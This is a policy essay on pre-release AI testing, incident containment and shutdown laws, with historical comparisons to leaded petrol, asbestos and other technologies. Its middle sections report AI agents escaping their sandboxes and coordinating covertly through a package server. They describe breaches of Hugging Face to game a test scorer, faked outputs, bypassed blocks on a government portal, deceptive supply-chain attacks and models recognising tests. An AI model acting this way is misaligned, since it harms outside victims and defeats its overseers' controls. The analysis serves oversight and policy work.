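A developer can test some combinations of AI agents before release, but the number of combinations grows quickly as more agents reach the market. Fifty kinds of agent can form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, before counting different versions or instructions. Customers decide which combinations occur, and some will include agents that rivals haven't built yet. Pre-release duties usually apply to each developer separately, so nobody is responsible for testing the whole market.

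A group of agents is easier to study when they are all copies of the same model. The agents that used a software package manager as a message board before attacking Hugging Face all belonged to OpenAI, so the company could have tested them as a group.

### What testers have found

Despite these limits, tests have revealed serious problems. In December 2025 AISI reported that none of the models it had tested showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. But during cyber tests in 2026, which AISI said involved seven models and 122 runs, AI agents took unrequested action against real people and organisations. CyberScoop reported that AISI had given the agents internet access and admitted that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour, but said the agents had gone further than it anticipated. The tests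 revealed a new kind of failure, but they also exposed outsiders to some of the risk.

AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, this time in a simulation. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model attacked simulated software projects outside the scope of its task. These were supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they depend on. The model created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It carried such an attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. When AISI clarified in the instructions that only listed, local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets.

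Failures this frequent are easy to find once someone has built the right test. At a rate of 29.2%, ten runs have a 97% chance of showing at least one attack, and at 6.3% the chance is nearly even. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, so the figures measure the model's tendencies rather than the product's risk to the public.

By contrast, OpenAI's own tests in realistic browsing and office settings showed that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. Both findings can be true, because a model may behave better in an office and worse in a hacking exercise. If the regulator had required only one of these tests, it would have had a misleading picture of the model.

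Testing also changed how OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), the company said that after several days of internal evaluations, it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI later reported that the model had found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during one evaluation. The company placed the model in its highest category of cyber risk and added safeguards before release.

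Testers found some faults only once they had the finished product. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which let its experts study the design, but they found two new vulnerabilities while attacking the released system. An attack that combined these with a technique for hijacking the agent worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

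### Why a clean result proves less

Tests are much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe, partly because they can miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 uses. A tester who runs it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing the behaviour. If the public then uses the model a million times a day, the behaviour will occur about 100 times a day.

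Models also increasingly recognise tests. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from genuine use, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and humans scored 0.92. The same year, Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated behaviour test. That figure may understate how often it recognised the test, since a model can do so without mentioning it.

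AISI regards this as the main limitation of its GPT-6 Astra result. A model that recognises a simulation may behave better than it would outside one, or it may carry out an attack that it would not attempt outside, because nobody real will be hurt. After reading the transcripts, AISI thought it possible that the model would attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

A test result also shows only what a model did with the tools, time and money it was given. Irregular, a security company, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model had improved sharply but solved none of the hardest challenges in its suite. Less than three months after the model's release, AISI reported that the model could break into Zero Energy and warned that even this showed only the minimum the models could do. A few days after release, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence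 of observed failures does not establish that the model behaves reliably across settings.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Models improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Unlike the Collingridge dilemma, this one would remain even if AI never became harder to control. According to the report, results from pre-release tests also do not reliably predict how a system will behave in the real world.

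Governments can respond partly by producing evidence sooner. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. No one can estimate the probability of an event in the last category. The paper proposes that one group write detailed scenarios while insurers separately estimate their likelihood and cost, and that they repeat the process to identify and assess more events. American terrorism insurers already do something like this. The Treasury has asked them to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a specific street corner in Atlanta.

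Writing detailed scenarios of harm would help insurers set premiums, since they have no record of AI catastrophes to work from. It could also reduce exaggerated fears, because a detailed scenario may turn out to require a long chain of unlikely events. But it can't guarantee that anyone will imagine the right scenario. Before 2025, a committee might have spent months on the dangers of insecure code without thinking that training a model to write it could lead the model to write that AI should enslave humanity.

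### Matching the rule to the harm

Tests before release are best at revealing what one model can do and how it misbehaves in situations that testers know how to build. They can find dangerous capabilities, common forms of misalignment and repeats of earlier incidents. Developers who skip them lose information that could change their decisions, which supports the demand for safeguards before release. But the value of these tests doesn't justify treating a pass as proof of safety, or testing only once. A model can cause harm while still in the laboratory, so some tests need to come before its developer gives it tools and internet access.

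Harms that are very rare, depend on how customers use a model, or arise between different companies' agents will often appear only once models are in use. Thierer argues that most failures are hard to foresee, and he is right about many of these. Making each developer test for longer would do little to prevent them. But learning by trial and error doesn't always require a full public release. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in a small experiment that harmed nobody. They could run it because OpenAI let outsiders fine-tune GPT-4o, which supports the case for giving independent researchers access to models. A government could require that access without delaying any product.

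Harms that tests miss strengthen the case for resilience, because defences and monitoring can work against harms nobody predicted. An authority that watched prices across the petrol market could notice rising margins even if every pricing program had passed its test. Liability helps less when several agents jointly cause a loss and none malfunctions, since a court would struggle to decide which developer should pay.

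## Whether AI harms can be contained once they appear

Tests before release miss some harms, so safety also depends on how quickly someone can detect a harm, stop it and repair the damage. In 2026 several AI agents broke into computer systems, and the record of those breaches shows how well containment worked.

### The breaches of 2026

OpenAI, its victims and outside investigators have published enough about three breaches to compare them. One was inside OpenAI, on a server that supplied software packages to agents in training and testing. The other two reached Hugging Face, the model repository, and a portal where Services Australia, a government agency, publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme.

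| | OpenAI's package server | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | June 26 to July 5 | July 11 to 13 | June 18 |
| Who noticed | OpenAI | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| Time to discovery | One day to the first alert, nine to the full extent | About two days; OpenAI took nine to learn of its own role | Roughly two months |
| Public disclosure | August 5 | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI | September 23 |
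| Reach | Administrator-level control of the server | 41 production workers, credentials, four private code repositories | Non-public files, but no patient records found |
| What ended it | OpenAI took the server offline | Hugging Face cut network access, after many agents' runs had ended | No known intervention |

Other developers had breaches too. In July, Anthropic disclosed some by its own models. Breaches by Google's Gemini models in May were not confirmed until September.

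### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the first signs to May, when agents began leaving each other messages on the package server. Around May 26, an internal team noticed some of this activity and saw that the agents had internet access they were not supposed to have.

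On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and use security holes, and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' activity overloaded the server on July 4, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, repaired it and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. A day later, agents had found a new way to exchange messages and were back on the internet.

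Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI has accepted that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The tool had worked on June 27, and OpenAI could have ended the test, but its staff misjudged what the alert meant. The company says that in early July even its incident response leaders did not grasp the importance of the message board.

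### How the attack ended

METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that there were about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face worker, a program that processes datasets, to having administrator access across several groups of machines.

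The attack ran over a weekend. Hugging Face's security tools picked up signs of it, but according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the alerts were ranked too low for anyone to piece them together while the attack was under way. The last recorded action came on the afternoon of July 13, after the security team had cut network access. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it had since changed its systems so a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

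OpenAI, the developer, took longer to find out. On July 17, after reading Hugging Face's announcement, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents' activity on its own systems. It found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them.

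Wijk and colleagues do not know why many agents' runs stopped early on July 12, a day before the attack was over. If the runs had used up their time or budget, the attack shrank for reasons unrelated to its detection.

Repair was relatively easy. Hugging Face closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. It found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers obtained by cheating. With the same access, agents whose goal required deleting or altering data might have done damage that took far longer to repair.

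### A breach that the victim never noticed

The Medicare case was worse in every respect except the damage. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got around repeated blocks on the portal. The agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The government is still investigating whether it also wrote files to an internal server.

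OpenAI discovered this during a review in August and emailed the agency's public inbox on September 10, 84 days after the agent first got in. Staff checked that inbox once a day and often found hoaxes in it. Another five days passed before the agency told Australia's cyber security centre. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay and wanted to know why government systems had missed the breach.

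Hugging Face was better prepared than most targets and noticed its intruders within days, but the Australian government learned of its intruder only because OpenAI told it.

### Withdrawing a model

Even a company that hosts its own model can take days to withdraw it. OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym tests on July 20. By July 23, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of models mainly responsible. On July 25, OpenAI halted all training and use of the main model and others derived from it, but on July 29 staff had to shut down another version they had since identified.

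Stopping a model also doesn't undo what its agents have already done. On July 19, agents built on a different internal model came across material that the earlier agents had left on OpenAI's systems and used it to regain administrator access. Containment therefore required cleaning up the computers as well as switching off the model.

Withdrawing one model may also fail to stop an agent that runs outside the model developer's systems. In USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explained that an agent consists of a model and a harness, a small program that can run almost anywhere and uses the model for reasoning. If OpenAI cut off its model, the harness could switch to one from Anthropic, Google or a Chinese company. OpenAI did not face this problem in July, when the agents were running in its own tests and it could have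 ended them.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it, though someone may be able to stop a particular agent, for example by shutting down the rented computers it runs on. But if an attacker owns the hardware, the target has to rely on its own defences and on the police.

The same property helped Hugging Face. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but were blocked by the providers' safeguards, which could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers to examine more than 17,000 recorded events. This took hours, while such work usually takes days. A ban on capable open-weight models would have removed that option. Providers could make up for much of that loss by giving verified defenders wider access to hosted models, and OpenAI has since enrolled Hugging Face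 in a programme of this kind.

Kapoor and Narayanan write that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. That gap limits how long a restriction on hosted models can keep a capability scarce. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and an open-weight model matches it in September. If the developer withdraws its model in April after an accident, the public loses the capability for five months. Defenders with access from January would have eight months to prepare. To keep the capability scarce after September, governments would have to stop developers from publishing such an open-weight model in every country where one could be built. The gap for hacking may differ from the gap for general ability, so an average is a poor guide to how much time defenders have.

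### Reporting deadlines

A reporting deadline cannot start until the developer notices the incident. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' role on the day it found the evidence, and told the public the next day. That would have met the 48-hour deadline House Democrats asked for, the 72-hour deadline in New York's RAISE Act and the 15-day deadline in Utah's failed bill.

An earlier starting point makes more difference. If a law had treated the trouble on the package server as a reportable incident, the deadlines would have fallen as follows:

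| What starts the clock | 48 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alert about the server, June 27 | June 29 | June 30 | July 12 |
| Administrator-level control found, July 5 | July 7 | July 8 | July 20 |
| OpenAI's role in the attack found, July 20 | July 22 | July 23 | August 4 |

Agents first ran code on Hugging Face's systems on July 11. If reports had been due within two or three days, a regulator would have heard about the server before then, whichever of the two earlier dates the deadline was counted from. With a 15-day deadline, the report could have arrived during the attack or a week after it. A law that covers only harm to outsiders would have produced no early report, whatever its deadline, so the definition of an incident matters at least as much as the deadline.

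An early report would have prevented the attack only if an official had understood it and persuaded OpenAI to stop testing within days. OpenAI's responders knew the system far better than any official would have, and they let the test continue in June. The report might have been more useful to other companies, which could have checked whether their agents were doing the same thing.

In the Medicare case, a 72-hour deadline would have brought OpenAI's email forward by a week even if OpenAI made its discovery on the last day of August. But a report to an American state would not have reached the Australian agency unless someone passed it on. To ensure that victims are warned, the law would have to make developers notify them directly. OpenAI's voluntary reporting framework, published on September 16, puts incidents that affect third parties on a "Slow Track". Developers can have good reason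 to delay publication until a security hole has been closed, since the details could help other attackers, but that reason does not apply to a private warning to the victim.

### Powers to order a shutdown

A regulator may also be able to order a developer to fix or withdraw a model. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, for example, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

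The United States has no equivalent federal power. On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Its central requirement is that developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026).

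Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill covering AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Operators would have to report incidents within 15 days to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order a slowdown or a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

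The bill would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face attack that preceded it. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack began in a test and came mainly from a model that OpenAI used only internally. The Medicare breach also involved an internal model, in what OpenAI called an internal evaluation. The bill's earnings threshold, as Broadband Breakfast describes it, might also exempt new models, since a model released this year earned nothing last year.

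Even a broader bill would have had timing problems. When Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, it did not know which model the attackers had used or whether it was hosted or open-weight. No official could have known which company to order to shut down its agents, and Hugging Face had cut the agents off three days earlier. A shutdown power is more useful against an attack that continues for weeks after investigators identify its source, or against a developer that refuses to act.

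Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch but let the company decide whether to use it, which avoids giving officials a power they could abuse. In the Hugging Face case, however, the company could already stop the test, and its staff saw no need to. News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul objected to the breadth of the bill, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed that a committee study the risks first. Kennedy rejected this as a further delay.

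Shutdowns can also do harm. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that businesses whose work depends on a model could face disruption overnight, especially if officials used the power too readily or without clear standards. This danger would be smaller if officials could order a company to isolate one group of agents, or cut off their internet access, before ordering it to withdraw a model that thousands of customers use. Isolating the agents would have been enough in the attack on Hugging Face.

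### Two interpretations of the record

Opponents of new legislation can point out that none of these breaches is known to have physically hurt anyone, and that the victims' systems kept working or were soon repaired. The United States had no federal AI safety statute at the time. Hugging Face stopped the attack with its own staff and tools. OpenAI disclosed its role within a day, gave outside investigators more than 1,000 transcripts and later paused some of its training.

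OpenAI also changed its monitoring. It now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying behaviour, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. On this view, companies learned from an error small enough to correct, much as Wildavsky would have predicted.

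Supporters of legislation can answer that the damage was small partly because the agents had limited goals. A victim identified the most serious breach a week before the developer knew that its own agents were responsible. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and warns that a similar attack could hit a bank or a hospital. In the Medicare case, the victim noticed nothing, and the agency received no email about it until September.

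Voluntary disclosure has limits as well. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) said that its models had attacked Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. Five weeks later, the outside investigators found that the agents had already worked out how to generate the answers and were mainly trying to fool the scorer. The public has this correction because OpenAI let them investigate, but OpenAI also set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. The investigators took no payment, but they acknowledged that, while drafting the report, they had considered whether it might discourage other companies from inviting such reviews.

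The damage was limited and detection was poor, so both sides are right about the facts they stress. It is still uncertain whether the same arrangements would limit the damage next time, and three kinds of evidence would help settle that question.

OpenAI could find out why so many runs ended on July 12. It would count in favour of the company's controls if a safeguard stopped them, but if the agents just ran out of time, Hugging Face was lucky that they didn't have longer.

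Outsiders could also check OpenAI's claim about its new monitoring by mixing records of the July attack with records of harmless work and measuring how many real problems the monitor catches, how soon, and how many false alarms it raises. Staff would soon ignore a monitor that raised a hundred false alarms a day. The test should include falsified records, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked some of the output, though only on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Replaying a known attack would still reveal little about a new kind of attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem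 is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

The number of breaches nobody has noticed is the hardest thing to find out. If developers and victims searched separately, the overlap between their findings would give a rough estimate. Suppose developers found 20 breaches in their records, victims found 10 in theirs, and five appeared on both lists. Developers would have found half of the breaches known to victims. If they also found half of the rest, there would be about 40 breaches in all, including 15 on neither list. The estimate would be too low if both groups tended to notice the same conspicuous cases. Both groups would also have to report everything they found, and a company has little reason to volunteer an embarrassing incident that nobody else knows about.

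Reporting laws are therefore useful beyond any single emergency. They would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face only if they had covered the earlier trouble inside OpenAI and someone had acted on the report. Without them, if the public hears of few breaches in a year, containment may be working, or most breaches may have gone unnoticed, as the one in Australia had until OpenAI's email arrived.

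## How earlier technologies were brought under control after they spread

The public record of AI breaches covers only a few months, which is too short to show how well people can control a technology once it is widespread. Older technologies have longer records. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* describes a study of ignored warnings whose editors asked when the first credible scientific warning came in each case and what the authorities then did. The table gives the answers for six technologies, along with what helped or hindered control and what damage remained. An action counts as effective if it markedly reduced the harm or people's exposure to it. The dates for leaded petrol refer to the United States, and those for asbestos refer to Britain.

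| Case | First credible warning | First effective action | Years between | What helped or hindered control | Damage that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | 1973, limits on lead | 51 | New cars needed unleaded fuel, but producers fought the limits | Lost intelligence, lead in soil |
| Asbestos | 1898 | 1985, ban on the two most dangerous types | 87 | Disease appeared decades after exposure | Continuing deaths, fibres in buildings |
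| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974 | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 13 | Few producers, and substitutes they could sell | A thinner ozone layer for decades |
| Thalidomide | 1960 | 1961, withdrawal from sale | 1 | A rare and visible injury, and other sedatives | More than 10,000 injured children |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | 1974, voluntary pause | 1 | Few laboratories, mostly with public funding | None known |
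| Internet worms | 1982 | 1988, repairs within days | 6 | Owners could repair their own machines, but many did not | Little from the first worm, more from later ones |

### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors was developing a more powerful engine, but the petrol ignited too early and made the engine knock. The company's chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, found that adding a lead compound to the petrol stopped the knocking. In 1922 Mansfield Clark, a chemist outside the company, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would settle in busy streets, according to Needleman and Gee in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. Midgley replied that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, though he admitted that the company had no experimental data.

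In October 1924 five workers died at a New Jersey plant that made the lead additive for petrol, some after hallucinations and paranoia. The Surgeon General called a conference the following May, where the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed. An expert committee then spent seven months studying 252 people, mostly drivers and garage and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but urged the government to keep investigating because longer exposure might reveal harm. The government did not do so, and for the next 40 years the industry conducted and paid for all the research on the additive.

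That research contained a basic mistake. The industry's leading toxicologist, Robert Kehoe, compared workers who handled the additive with others who did not handle it but breathed the same plant's air. He found lead in both groups and concluded that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that nobody alive could serve as an unexposed comparison, because pollution had reached everyone. He used Greenland ice and ancient remains instead, and he and his colleagues estimated that people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors.

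The damage was also hard to see in any one child. Needleman's research in the 1970s linked lead in children's milk teeth to an average loss of about five IQ points, which the industry dismissed as small. But if IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, lowering every score by five points raises the number of children below 70 from about 23,000 in a million to about 48,000. The number above 130 falls from about 23,000 to about 10,000.

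Leaded petrol could finally be withdrawn because General Motors chose to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970 by fitting catalytic converters, which lead ruins. That choice had little to do with protecting children. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also wanted limits on health grounds, in case someone invented a converter that lead did not damage, and issued them in December 1973. Producers sued and won, but lost on appeal in 1976. Over the next four years, the amount of lead in American petrol fell by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* reports that the proportion of children in Shanghai with high blood lead fell from 57.8% in 1997, when the city began its phase-out, to 25.7% a year later.

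The rest of the world took much longer. In 2002, 117 countries still used leaded petrol, and Algeria became the last to stop selling it for cars in July 2021, according to the UN Environment Programme's statement *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). By then vehicles had released more than nine million tonnes of lead. In *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, Chen, Gazze and colleagues (2025) expect the lead in soil to persist for centuries, and attribute 30% to 40% of the lead in London's airborne particles to petrol burned decades ago. The loss of intelligence from lead exposure is also permanent. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites one estimate of 824 million IQ points lost among Americans alive in 2015.

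Some government action protected leaded petrol, so a lack of regulation does not fully explain the 51-year delay. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising the product, which it declared entirely safe for motorists and the public. Competitors had an alternative to sell. Midgley himself had driven a car on a blend containing 30% alcohol in 1921, although he thought that alcohol from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. After his company invested in lead, he and his superior denied that any alternative existed.

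### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous, fire-resistant mineral that builders put in insulation, roofing and ceilings. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that its dust was injuring workers and that the particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, but they covered only some factory processes. Researchers confirmed a link to lung cancer in 1955 and to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, in 1960. Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in 1985 and white asbestos in 1999.

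Even Prospect's *Over-precautionary tales*, a critical review of the European Environment Agency's work, accepts that the early warnings about asbestos were well founded and that ignoring them had devastating consequences.

Later controls on asbestos were weak for two reasons. First, mesothelioma usually appears 30 or more years after exposure, so each year's deaths reflect the working conditions of a previous generation. More than 5,000 people in Britain still die each year from asbestos they inhaled long ago. Second, a ban leaves existing asbestos in place, and anyone who drills into an old ceiling may release more.

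In the United States, the EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989, after ten years of work. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, ruling that the agency had not shown that less burdensome rules would be inadequate. The EPA did not ban white asbestos, the only type still in use in the country, until 2024. A heavy burden of proof on the regulator can therefore delay action even when nobody seriously disputes the danger.

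### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Midgley also helped invent chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators and spray cans because they don't burn and aren't poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, the gas that shields people from ultraviolet light.

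The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured any ozone loss. The ban reduced one use in one country while other uses kept growing. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, slowed its search for substitutes around 1980, when further American rules began to look unlikely, and revived it in 1986. In this case, weaker regulatory pressure seems to have delayed the substitutes that would make it cheap to control CFCs.

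In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. They could show this because staff there had been measuring ozone since 1957. An American satellite had recorded the low values too, but its software had flagged them as possible errors.

Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It first required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs. As the evidence grew and substitutes improved, governments tightened it to a full phase-out, restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, and paid poorer countries to switch. Production of the chemicals has since fallen by about 99%. According to a 2022 UN scientific assessment, the ozone over Antarctica should return to its 1980 level around 2066.

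Monitoring also exposed cheating. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, although no country reported making it. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again soon afterwards. Many of the substitutes for CFCs warm the climate, so governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those as well.

### Thalidomide

The German company Grünenthal introduced thalidomide as a sedative in the late 1950s, and doctors soon prescribed it for morning sickness. *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy* reports that tests on rodents had found the drug non-toxic. Those results were misleading because mice are much less sensitive to it than rabbits or primates.

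The earliest published warning about thalidomide was about nerve damage. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* describes a December 1960 letter to the *British Medical Journal* in which the doctor Leslie Florence reported numbness in the feet and hands of patients who had taken the drug for many months. Frances Kelsey, who was reviewing the drug for the US Food and Drug Administration, took the nerve damage as a reason to ask whether it was also safe during pregnancy. She withheld approval, and the United States largely escaped the birth defects that thalidomide caused elsewhere.

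In November 1961 the German physician Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to babies born with hands attached almost directly to their shoulders. The drug's makers and distributors withdrew it in Germany and Britain within weeks, and in most other countries by the end of 1962. *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)* recounts that doctors could make the connection because the injury was conspicuous and had been extremely rare. If thalidomide had slightly raised the rate of a common condition such as asthma, they might have needed decades to find the link.

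Thalidomide was withdrawn faster than any other harmful product in the table, but this did not help the children it had already injured. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, puts their number at more than 10,000 and reports that the drug causes damage when taken between about the 20th and 36th day after fertilisation. By the time doctors could see the harm in a newborn, many other women had already taken the drug during the same stage of pregnancy.

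Thalidomide came back into use after its withdrawal because it was found to treat complications of leprosy and a bone marrow cancer. Doctors now prescribe it under schemes that check whether patients are pregnant. But in Brazil, where leprosy is common, some patients have shared their tablets with others, and more children have been born with the same injuries.

### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

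In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and insert it into bacteria, which then copied it. Some planned to use DNA from viruses that cause tumours in animals. The bacteria were related to those in the human gut, so colleagues worried that an escaped strain might spread cancer.

Scientists at a 1973 conference raised the risks of recombinant DNA research in a public letter. In July 1974 a group under the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with graded precautions. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into guidelines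 that the researchers it funded had to follow.

Restrictions on genetic engineering came before the technology spread, and they loosened as people learned more. Researchers tested the feared event by exposing mice to bacteria that carried DNA from a tumour virus, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. The US National Institutes of Health relaxed its guidelines step by step from 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. A biotechnology industry developed despite the delay. Genentech made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and patients could buy it four years later.

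The pause probably did little harm, and it gave scientists time to run experiments that could settle whether the work was dangerous. But Asilomar does not prove that early restraint prevents disasters, since the danger was apparently small to begin with. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later attacked the restrictions as needless. Restraint was also easier for these scientists than it would be for AI companies, because relatively few laboratories could do the work and most depended on public grants that a funder could withdraw.

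### Internet worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. John Shoch and Jon Hupp, researchers at Xerox, built worms in the early 1980s to share work among idle office computers. One night a copy became corrupted and spread, and by morning it had crashed machines throughout the building. As they wrote in 1982, they stopped the worm with an emergency command they had built in beforehand.

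On November 2, 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that exploited weak passwords and flaws in common programs. To avoid infecting the same machine repeatedly, the worm checked whether a copy was already running, but Morris made it ignore the result one time in seven, and the extra copies overloaded the machines. The worm reached perhaps 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time. Programmers at several universities analysed it and circulated fixes within a day or two. Later that month the Defense Department funded a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University so that people who discovered such attacks would know whom to call.

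People still didn't need a licence to write software or connect a computer to the internet after the Morris worm. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan credit the later defence against worms to better operating systems and browsers, automated testing, faster repairs, and payments to people who report flaws. This is the best historical example for supporters of resilience. But the government also helped by funding the coordination centre and prosecuting Morris, who was convicted in 1990.

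Defending computers against worms also took many years and often failed. In January 2003, the number of machines infected by the Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but tens of thousands of machines did not have it. In 2004 Microsoft switched on a firewall by default, which protected users who took no precautions themselves. Even so, the WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers in 2017, including many in British hospitals, two months after Microsoft had released a patch. A security researcher stopped most of its spread by registering a web address that the worm checked before attacking.

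### Missed warnings and false alarms

All but one of these six cases ended in real damage, so they may make early warnings look more reliable than they are. The best-known collection of such cases, the European Environment Agency's 2001 report *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, has the same problem. Its 14 case studies include asbestos, CFCs and mad cow disease. *Late Lessons* concluded that authorities had ignored "loud and late" warnings as well as early ones.

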